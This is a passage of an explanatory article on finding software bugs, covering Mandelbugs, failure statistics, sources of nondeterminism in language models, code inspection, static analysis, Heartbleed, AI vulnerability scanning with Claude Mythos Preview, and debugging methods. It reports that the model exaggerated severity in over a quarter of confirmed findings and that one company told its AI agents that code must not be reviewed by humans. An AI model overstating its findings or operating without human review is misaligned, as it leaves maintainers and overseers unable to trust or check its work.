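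Programmers also use the slang term Mandelbug, after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, for a bug whose failures appear chaotic, and researchers have adopted it. The failures can appear chaotic because other software or the hardware influences whether the fault takes effect. They can also appear so because a long delay separates the wrong state from the visible failure, so repeating the last few actions misses the one that caused it. Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024), in *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, define Mandelbugs by their dependence on the system's environment and show that operators can often deal with the failures by changing that environment instead of the code.

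The researchers use "Heisenbugs" for Mandelbugs that vanish or change when somebody investigates them. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) describes another subclass, aging-related bugs, whose effects build up while a system runs. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence system near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A rounding error in the Patriot's software had a greater effect the longer the system stayed on. The system might have worked against the same missile soon after a restart, so the time since the last restart was part of the input.

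Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, examined faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Weiss and colleagues report that 61.4% of the 520 faults were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs, including a few aging-related ones. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, estimated that roughly 20 to 40% of the bugs in one product in use were Mandelbugs.

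These shares are far below Gray's 131 out of 132. The methods differ, since Gray counted faults by whether a retry failed, and one recurring bug could have been logged many times. Chillarege also found that the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall as the product aged, contrary to Gray's reasoning, though one product is not enough to settle the matter. Even on the lower estimates, at least one bug in five may fail to reappear when somebody repeats the same steps. The testing consultancy Satisfice describes an intermittent problem as one that testers have seen but "cannot yet manifest on demand". They may be able to later, because the apparent randomness may only reflect conditions that nobody has identified.

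### Random failures from a repeatable bug

Even a Bohrbug can look random to the people who operate a program. In the array of 1,300,000,001 integers from the binary search example, the faulty code finds every item up to position 975,000,000 and crashes on every item after it. The result for any particular item never changes. But if thousands of users look up items at random, about a quarter of the searches crash, at irregular moments determined by the requests.

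Most bugs fail much less often than that. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the failures that customers had reported in nine of its major products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, summarised the data by how long, on average, one installation would have to run before a given fault caused a failure:

| Average use before a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user meets |
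|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. In a product with 1,000 such faults, the 334 rarest would together cause about 0.07 failures a year at one installation (334 / 5,000). The four most frequent would cause about 2.5 (4 / 1.58), nearly forty times as many. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products.

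If 5,000 customers use a product all year, one of them can expect to meet a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that studies of faults seldom record how much people used the software, and that IBM had the figures because it charged customers by machine usage. The table does not separate Bohrbugs from Mandelbugs, because a bug that always causes a failure on one very rare input can produce the same record of failures as a bug that needs a very rare schedule.

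Testers can reason in the other direction, from a run of successes to a limit on the failure rate. Suppose that each test has the same unknown probability *p* of failing and that the tests are independent. The probability that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

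Jones quotes a correspondent's related rule of thumb: after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next *n* hours is about 50%. This can be derived by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely before the tests. After *n* successful tests, the chance that the next *n* will all succeed is then (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), which is close to one half. The two rules are compatible because the first gives an upper limit on the failure rate, while the second averages over all the rates that the successful tests leave possible.

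The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a fix for an intermittent bug has worked. If the bug used to appear on average once in 1,000 runs and the fix did nothing, there would still be about a 37% chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row. For 3,000 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. Satisfice therefore warns testers to be wary of any fix to an intermittent bug.

These limits hold only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. Random searches among the first 900 million items of the array would all succeed, so they would not reveal the failures in the last quarter. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes the effect of varying user input on the number of reported faults as important but rarely studied. The 3/*n* rule does not depend on the system's internals, so it works equally well for a chatbot. If 3,000 questions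 drawn at random from real use produce no wrong answers, the same limit of one in a thousand applies to further questions from the same source.

### Why a model's answers vary

A neural network with fixed weights and a fixed order of arithmetic is a deterministic function, so an image classifier that labels a certain photograph of a dog as a wolf will do so every time. The output of language models varies more, partly because their operators intend it to.

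At each step, a language model produces a score for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software around the model converts the scores *z* into probabilities and draws one token at random:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the operator or the user sets. Suppose somebody asks for the year of a battle, and the software must choose between two tokens, the wrong year with a score of 2 and the right year with a score of 1. It picks the wrong year 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. The formula cannot divide by 0, so at temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score, and the answer is wrong every time. The learned error is in the scores. Sampling at a temperature of 1 still gives the right year in about a quarter of the answers, but removing the randomness makes the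 error as repeatable as a Bohrbug.

Even the random draws can be repeated. Computers normally generate them with a formula from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a system for running language models that lets users set a seed for each request, so that they can repeat an answer at temperatures above zero.

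In practice, though, the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero, partly because of rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 is 1 followed by twenty zeros, because 0.1 is too small to change such a large number. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. A language model adds up vast numbers of products, usually in lower precision than this.

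Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argue that the order varies mainly because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service (Thinking Machines' research blog *Connectionism*, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because graphics processors do thousands of calculations at once and add up the results as they arrive, but He and colleagues say that running a language model usually involves no additions of that kind.

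Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. When there are many requests, each part of the processor can do the sums for one request alone. When there are only a few, the software keeps the processor busy by splitting a long sum into pieces, giving them to different parts and adding the partial results. The two methods round at different points, so the scores can differ in their last digits. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks highest. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the text may differ too.

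To measure the effect, the lab requested 1,000 completions at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the usual software produced 80 different texts. The researchers then replaced the routines that did the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. For one operation, the new version splits long sums into pieces of a fixed length, whereas the old one split them into a fixed number of pieces. With these changes, all 1,000 completions were identical.

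The experiment shows that engineers can remove this variation without changing the weights. It provides little evidence about errors, since two texts count as different if they differ by a single word, and all 80 may have been equally accurate. The remedy also slows the system. LMSYS cites a 61.5% slowdown from the lab's own report and gives an average of 34.35% for LMSYS's later version.

Other people's requests affect a chatbot's answer much as the schedule affects the bank balance. In both cases, the customer can't see or control that part of the input. But a schedule that loses a deposit violates the program's specification, while both ways of rounding a sum are legitimate. Bugs in the software that runs a model can also add variation, as a miscompiled token-selection routine did at Anthropic in 2025.

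### The same question in different words

People also call a model unpredictable when a small change of wording changes its answer. This is sensitivity, which is separate from repeatability, or whether the model gives the same answer each time it runs on an identical input. If somebody asks a question in twenty wordings, fifty times each, the model might give the same right answer every time for fourteen wordings and the same wrong answer every time for the other six. That model is perfectly repeatable but sensitive to wording, so fixing the order of sums would not correct the six wrong answers.

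Ordinary programs can be just as sensitive. The binary search succeeds at position 975,000,000 and crashes at the next one, and a missing semicolon stops a C program from compiling. But programmers don't treat a program with a missing semicolon as the same input, whereas chatbot users expect different phrasings of a question to be equivalent, even though nobody has listed which ones are. Testers can use that expectation as a partial oracle. If two phrasings of a factual question get contradictory answers, a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

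For looser requests, a change in the output may be harmless. Trail of Bits gives the example of asking a model to add error handling to a function. The model might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and each would be reasonable. The output varies because the request doesn't specify which approach to take, and a programmer given the same request on two different days might also respond differently.

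In the essay's best example of a learned error, the failure did not vary. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three gave the same translation, with no warning that it changed the function's meaning. Adding 1 to the largest C integer has an undefined result, while Python produces a larger number. According to the essay, nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its programmer expected in that case.

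This example weakens the argument from determinism. A compiler that made the same mistranslation every time would be deterministic, but nobody would trust it. One that chose at random among correct translations would be safe, though its outputs would be harder to compare. Programmers rely on compilers because they preserve meaning, and the essay's stronger argument is that language models come with no such guarantee.

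Determinism therefore does not distinguish bugs from learned errors, since many bugs come and go with conditions that nobody is controlling, and many learned errors return every time. Making a failure repeatable helps an investigator more when the failure is a bug. A programmer who can reproduce the schedule that loses a deposit can follow the balance through each step and see where it goes wrong. Someone who exactly reproduces the computation behind a chatbot's wrong date gets the same scores and intermediate values, but still has no specification to show which of them should have been different.

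## Finding bugs by reading source code

Someone who reads C can find the bug in this function without running it:

```
/* Return the average of the positive readings. */
double average_positive(double readings[], int count) {
    double total = 0;
    int used = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        if (readings[i] > 0)
            total = total + readings[i];
        used = used + 1;
    }
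    return total / used;
}
```

The reader starts with the innermost statement and works outwards. The `if` adds a reading to `total` when the reading is positive. The next line adds 1 to `used` for every reading. After the loop, `total` holds the sum of the positive readings and `used` holds the number of all readings. The function then divides `total` by `used`. For readings of 4, -1 and 5 it returns 9 / 3 = 3, but the average of the positive readings is 4.5. Programmers call this way of reading stepwise abstraction. The reader works out what each small piece does, combines the pieces into a description of the whole, and compares the description with the specification, which here is the comment.

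This works because the C standard gives each of these statements a fixed meaning, so the reader doesn't have to guess what they do. The names help too. The processor ignores them, and the function would return the same results if the programmer had written `x7` instead of `used`. But the name suggests that the programmer meant to count the readings used in the average, and the code counts something else. (The weights of a neural network have no such names.)

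The function also depends only on the two values it receives, so the reader can judge it without knowing where the readings come from. People can check a program far too large to keep in mind if they can read it one part at a time like this. Checking is much harder when the parts interfere with each other. In the lost deposit example, the line that updates the balance looks right by itself, and a reader notices the bug only by imagining two threads running it at once.

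### Inspections at IBM

In the 1970s Michael Fagan of IBM turned the reading of code into a formal procedure. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, published in 1976, recommends a team of about four: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator who runs the inspection and preferably works on a different project. They go through five steps:

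1. **Overview.** The designer explains the program to the others and hands out the documents. A team that has already inspected the design can skip this step when it inspects the code.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone, with a list of the kinds of error that earlier inspections found most often.
3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the programmer, explains the code aloud in other words, covering every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator notes its type and severity, and nobody discusses how to fix it.
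4. **Rework.** The programmer corrects the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks each correction. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Formal inspection is slow. Fagan suggested covering about 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, and limiting each meeting to two hours. O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections* lists checklists and the rule against discussing corrections among the features that distinguish an inspection from an ordinary review.

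Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna found 82% of its known errors. Programmers found the rest in unit tests, and no more appeared in the acceptance test or the first six months of use, though nobody knows how many remained undetected. In a comparison at IBM, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that programmers had reviewed in less formal walk-throughs. Fagan had an interest in the method's success, however, and later ran a company built on it.

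Fagan thought that the meeting found far more errors than preparation did, but later users disagreed. Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, summarises findings that people detect most defects while preparing and that the meeting mainly brings their results together. Some teams have therefore dropped the meeting.

### Reading compared with testing

Fagan's figures come from projects where the same people both inspected and tested, so they don't show which activity finds more bugs in the same time. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a controlled experiment on this, and a journal published it in 1987. The participants were 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. They worked on four programs of between 145 and 365 lines, which contained 34 known faults in total. Each participant used three techniques, each on a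 different program:

- Code readers worked by stepwise abstraction, compared their description with the specification, and never ran the program.
- Functional testers chose inputs from the specification and ran the program, but did not see its source code.
- Structural testers read the source code and chose inputs until every statement had run at least once, then checked the outputs against the specification.

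Among the professionals, code reading found the most faults and found them fastest. Functional testing came second in number of faults. In one of the two student groups, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other the techniques did not differ. Readers were better at finding faults in how parts of a program pass data to each other, and functional testers were better at finding faults in the order of its steps. Readers also estimated most accurately how many faults they had found, which helps in deciding when to stop.

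Other researchers have repeated the experiment, mostly with students, and code reading has not kept its lead. In 1995, Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott found no reliable difference between the techniques in the number of faults detected. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran their version eight times at several sites and reported the results in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012). Equivalence partitioning and branch testing did equally well, and both found more faults than code reading, whose success varied greatly between programs.

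The professionals' experience may explain the difference, since reading code depends more on skill than following a recipe for choosing test inputs. Differences between the programs may also explain it, and no study has separated the two. All of these programs were small enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The experiments do show that reading finds a substantial share of bugs without running the program, and that these are partly different from the bugs testing finds.

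### Static analysis and Rice's theorem

Some of this reading is mechanical enough for a program to do. A static analyser examines the text of another program without running it. It can catch the C function that returned `i` without setting it, for example, by following each path through the function and checking whether `i` receives a value before the program uses it.

More elaborate analysers track the range of values each variable could have. In the binary search, `low` and `high` are positions in an array, so each could be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,646. Their sum could therefore reach 4,294,967,292, which is too large for an `int`, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. Unlike testing, this doesn't require an array of a billion items. But the analyser gives the same warning for a program that only searches lists of ten names, unless it can work out from the rest of the code that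 the lists are short. If its makers suppress such warnings to avoid false alarms, it will miss some real overflows.

No design can remove this trade-off completely, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

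Computing factorials is such a property. Suppose that a tool could always tell whether a program computes the factorial of every number it receives. Take any program *P* and any input *x*, and write a new program that does the following when it receives a number *n*:

1. Run *P* on *x* and throw away the result.
2. Return the factorial of *n*.

The new program computes factorials if *P* finishes on *x* and never returns anything if *P* runs forever. The tool's result for the new program would therefore show whether *P* finishes on *x*. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist. With small changes, the argument covers every other property of this type.

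The theorem rules out only a tool that always gives an answer, is always right and works on all programs. A tool can still settle the question for most programs that people write and return "unknown" for the rest, or catch every overflow if its users accept false alarms. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the text itself, such as whether a line is longer than 80 characters. Its proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all, although a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

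In practice, analysers miss bugs for the more ordinary reason that the code doesn't contain the specification. An article published by O'Reilly describes an app that an AI model wrote to show the author when to leave home for the bus. The app read the timetable data correctly and predicted arrivals to the minute, but for buses going the wrong way, because the model had picked the wrong stop. No one reading the code could find this bug without knowing where the author wanted to go.

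The article also argues that analysing code alone can find only about half of all security bugs. It cites evaluations by the US standards institute NIST, in which the best tools levelled off at 50 to 60%, and an older estimate that half of all security defects are design flaws. The similarity between these figures doesn't show that the bugs the tools miss are the design flaws. The article's most recent evidence also fits the claim poorly. In a 2024 study of 815 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities, five analysers together missed only 22% completely. Irrelevant warnings were the more serious problem in that study, as 76% of the warnings in the vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. The author is promoting his own tool, which derives requirements from a project's documents and discussions before it examines the code. The tool did find a real bug in Gson, a widely used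 Google library, which accepted a duplicate entry without reporting an error if the first value was null.

### Heartbleed

Anyone can read the source code of OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's web servers use to encrypt their traffic. Its released versions contained the Heartbleed bug from March 2012, but nobody reported it until April 2014.

The bug was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and a number giving the text's length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL's code copied that many bytes into the reply without checking the number. If the number was larger than the text's real length, the reply also included whatever was next to the text in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The fix compares the number with the real size of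 the message and discards the message if the number is too large.

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, had helped write the published standard for heartbeats, which already required programs to discard such messages. Another OpenSSL developer reviewed the change before accepting it and didn't notice the missing check either. Every line in the code did what it appeared to do, so to find the bug a reader had to think of the check that should have been there.

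Static analysers also missed the bug. The makers of Coverity, a leading analyser, acknowledged that it had not reported the bug because it could not detect that the number came from an untrusted source. They then added a rule that treats a number as untrusted if the code rearranges its bytes, as programs commonly do with data from a network.

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, is evidence that making source code public does not ensure that people will read it. Open-source programmers like to say that every bug is easy to find with enough eyes on the code, but this applies only if people actually read it. Careful reading did uncover Heartbleed. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, has said that he found the bug while auditing the code line by line. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately, at almost the same time, while improving a testing tool.

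### Bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, AI models could do the kind of source code reading that few people had the patience for. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a new model from their employer, Anthropic, to search well-known programs for vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker can use to do harm.

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest ratings. Each copy read the code, guessed what might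 be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess, so the successes came from both reading the code and running it. The copy then wrote a report, and another copy judged whether the bug was real and important.

The oldest bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, it keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that the other has not confirmed receiving. When a confirmation arrives for a range of data, OpenBSD deletes any gaps that the range fills and may add a new gap at the end of the list. It checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start. It then compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers. As in the binary search, this arithmetic was correct for every value the programmers expected, but it failed if two positions were more than about two billion apart. An absurd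 starting position could therefore make two conditions true that should exclude each other. The program would then delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to it, and crash.

The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mark blocks that belong to no slice. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but nothing stopped the count from reaching 65,535. If it did, FFmpeg could not tell blocks in the slice with that number from blocks in no slice. It would then treat a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour and write outside its memory. Programmers introduced the mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it harmful. Carlini and colleagues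 do not consider it critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

Automated testing tools had executed the faulty FFmpeg line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. The tools missed it because those runs used ordinary numbers of slices, for which the line works correctly. Someone reading the source code can see that the table and the counter have different limits without a video that reaches either one.

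The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the old bug. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

### How many of the reports are right

Carlini and colleagues said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but more than 99% of them had no patch yet, so they could not publish the details of those. As evidence of the reports' quality, they said that human experts who checked 198 of them gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%.

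In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that agreement about severity doesn't show how often the model wrongly called correct code vulnerable. Other researchers had found that similar models that detect nearly every real bug also report convincing bugs in code that programmers have already repaired. Schneier and Lie pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. This supports the claim that AI models in general can now find such bugs, but weakens the case that Anthropic's model is exceptional.

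In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave better figures. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating, so more than a quarter of the findings were real bugs whose severity the model had exaggerated. This is a good record for a bug finder, but not as good as the 198 reports suggested. It covers only reports that had survived the model's own screening, and it doesn't show how many bugs the model missed. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) still found the data suspicious, because so few of the vulnerabilities had patches and Anthropic released so few details. Anthropic's explanation was that maintainers were overloaded and that the usual 90 days before disclosure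 had not passed.

The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, have published more detailed results. Curl has about 176,000 lines of C. At Fagan's pace, a team of four would need more than 10,000 hours of work to inspect it once. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of this code by someone with access to Mythos Preview. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

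These results seem much worse than Anthropic's, but the difference may be partly due to the kind of bug. Anthropic's researchers had concentrated on memory errors, such as FFmpeg's write outside its allocated memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors while the program runs, so the model could confirm a suspected bug by producing an input that made the tool report an error. An earlier model had reported 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. The scan of curl found no memory errors that counted as vulnerabilities. Judging the other suspected vulnerabilities required deciding how curl should behave, and the model's judgments differed from the maintainers'.

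Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone before Mythos was used. But he also wrote that AI tools are much better at finding mistakes in source code than any earlier analysers. He had seen them detect comments that disagree with the code below them, as in `average_positive`, and places where curl's code departs from the published rules of a protocol, as OpenSSL's did in Heartbleed. His opinion had changed considerably since the start of the year, when, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, he was still complaining about worthless AI bug reports.

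Later in the year, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an October release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough for the project to bring the date forward. Some may have entered the code after the May scan, but the scan probably missed others.

In November, another Anthropic service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

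| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the message's subject line gives a success rate of 11%. That figure is lower partly because the maintainers had raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Users had never run into most of the bugs, but a person still had to spend time reading and judging each report.

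### Code that nobody has read

Few companies still hold inspections like Fagan's. In the lighter review that replaced them, a programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it and comment before it becomes part of the program. Reviewers can keep up only if they read code about as fast as others write it, and AI models now write code faster than people can read it.

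He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The volume was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of people who reviewed had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Review changed in character as well:

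| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and this share stayed the same over time. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but a reviewer can also approve code without reading it.

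The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. Programmers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were not noticeably more likely to follow their own changes with bug fixes when AI had written the code. The missing human reviews might still have caught bugs, because a change that nobody reverses can contain a bug that nobody has noticed, as OpenSSL did for two years. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss such defects. The study also covers only one company, which is unusually enthusiastic about AI.

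There are signs of the same change elsewhere. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found about half as many human comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. Comments also declined on pull requests with no trace of AI, so the quality of AI-written code cannot be the whole explanation, and reviewers may have less attention to give.

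Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Similarly, 47% said that their reviews were now less thorough than they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. Most respondents who used AI to review code thought that it made their reviews better and faster, but AI users reported no less difficulty keeping up than other respondents. These are the opinions of the 9% of invited developers who responded, and the heaviest users of AI review may have turned to it because they had the most code to review.

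Some companies have stopped expecting people to read the code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Where people still review code, they more often find that its authors cannot explain their own changes. One developer described asking colleagues why they had written something a certain way and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that." A reviewer can still work out what each statement does, but a name like `used` may no longer be evidence of what any person meant.

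## Finding bugs by running the program

A programmer can discover that a piece of code has a bug by running it, without understanding or even reading it. For example, running `average_positive` on the readings 4, -1 and 5 gives the wrong average, which shows that the function has a bug but not where the bug is. Debugging means working back from a failure like this to the fault that caused it.

Because the wrong state comes before the visible failure, O'Reilly's *How Failures Come to Be*, the first chapter of a textbook on debugging, advises programmers to start from the failure and reason backwards. The aim is to find the step at which a value first became wrong, because the fault is usually in or near the statement the program was executing then.

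### Four hypotheses about one failure

Andreas Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, a later chapter of the same book, recommends treating a failing program as scientists treat a natural phenomenon that they can't yet explain. The programmer first makes the failure happen again, and then repeats these steps:

1. Think of a cause that would explain the observations so far.
2. Work out what else must be true if that is the cause.
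3. Run an experiment to see whether it is true.
4. If it is, make the hypothesis more precise. If not, look for another one.

The search ends when a hypothesis explains the failure and correctly predicts that a particular change will remove it. Zeller's example is a C program called `sample`, which should sort the numbers the user types after its name. For `sample 11 14`, it should print `11 14` but prints `0 11`.

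| Hypothesis | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program prints a 0 because its list of numbers starts with a 0 | Stop before the printing and look at the list | The first number is 0, as predicted |
| Everything is still right when the sorting function starts | Stop at the start of that function | Wrong: the list is 11, 14, 0 and its size is 3 |
| The wrong size causes the failure | Change the size to 2 by hand and let the program continue | It prints `11 14`, as predicted |
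| The size is wrong because the program passes `argc` to the sorting function instead of `argc - 1` | Edit that line and compile again | It prints `11 14`, as predicted |

In C, `argc` counts the words on the command line, including the program's own name. The function therefore sorted three numbers, and the third was whatever the memory after the list contained. That value happened to be 0, so the sort moved it to the front. If it had been 20, the program would have printed the right answer despite the wrong size.

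A programmer who skips the first experiment could spend hours on the sorting when the fault is in the printing. The third experiment is the most informative because changing the size showed that it affected the result, while looking at it had shown only that it was wrong.

Zeller advises programmers to write down every hypothesis and result, because they otherwise forget what they have already ruled out. For simple bugs this is more trouble than it is worth, so he suggests guessing informally for ten minutes before starting a written log. Explaining the problem to someone also helps. One university kept a teddy bear near its help desk, and students had to describe their bugs to the bear before they could speak to a person.

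### Breakpoints, logs and recordings

Zeller ran the first three experiments in a debugger, a tool that controls another program while it runs. The programmer sets a breakpoint on a line, and the program stops whenever it reaches that line. The programmer can then inspect the variables, change them, or continue one line at a time. A breakpoint shows the program's state at one moment but little about how it got there, so if the size is already wrong, the programmer has to set an earlier breakpoint and start again. Stopping also changes the timing, which makes some bugs disappear.

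A log covers a longer period in less detail. The programmer adds statements that write chosen values, such as an account's balance before and after each deposit, to a file during the run. Logs show the order of events and may be the only evidence of a failure that happened last week on a customer's computer. But the programmer has to decide what to record before knowing what will go wrong.

Record-and-replay tools save a program's inputs and feed them back later, so the programmer can repeat one run and stop it a little earlier each time. A tool that records only keystrokes and mouse clicks can often reproduce a crash in a web browser, but not the lost deposit, which depends on the order in which two threads read and write the balance. *An introduction to Delta Debugging* mentions a tool, DejaVu, that can also repeat the order in which a Java program's threads run.

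In a method called algorithmic debugging, a tool also chooses where to look. Zeller's example is a sorting function that turns the list 2, 1, 3 into 3, 1, 2. The function sorts everything after the first number and is then meant to insert the first number in the right place. The tool shows the programmer the result of each smaller step, and the programmer says whether it is correct. Sorting 1, 3 wrongly gave 3, 1. Sorting the single number 3 correctly gave 3. Inserting 1 into the list containing 3 wrongly gave 3, 1, and this step did not depend on any other. The fault must therefore be in the code that inserts a number, which puts a small number at the end of the list instead of the beginning.

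This takes only a few questions because anyone can see whether three numbers are in order. But large programs call millions of functions, many of which work on shared data. Zeller points out that debugging a compiler this way might require somebody to say whether 4 megabytes of executable code are correct.

### Program slicing

The search is easier if the programmer can ignore most of the program. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, described an automatic way to remove statements that have nothing to do with a wrong value. The programmer chooses a variable and a line, and a tool collects the statements that could affect the variable's value at that line:

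1. It keeps each statement that could have set the variable.
2. It keeps each condition or loop that controls whether those statements run.
3. It repeats both steps for every variable that the kept statements use, until it finds nothing new.

For the variable `used` on the last line of `average_positive`, this leaves:

```
int used = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
    used = used + 1;
}
```

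The slice omits the test for positive readings, because the test affects only `total`. This makes it easy to see that `used` ends up equal to `count` whatever the readings are. Slicing helps less if the programmer starts from the function's return value, because every statement in the function affects that value.

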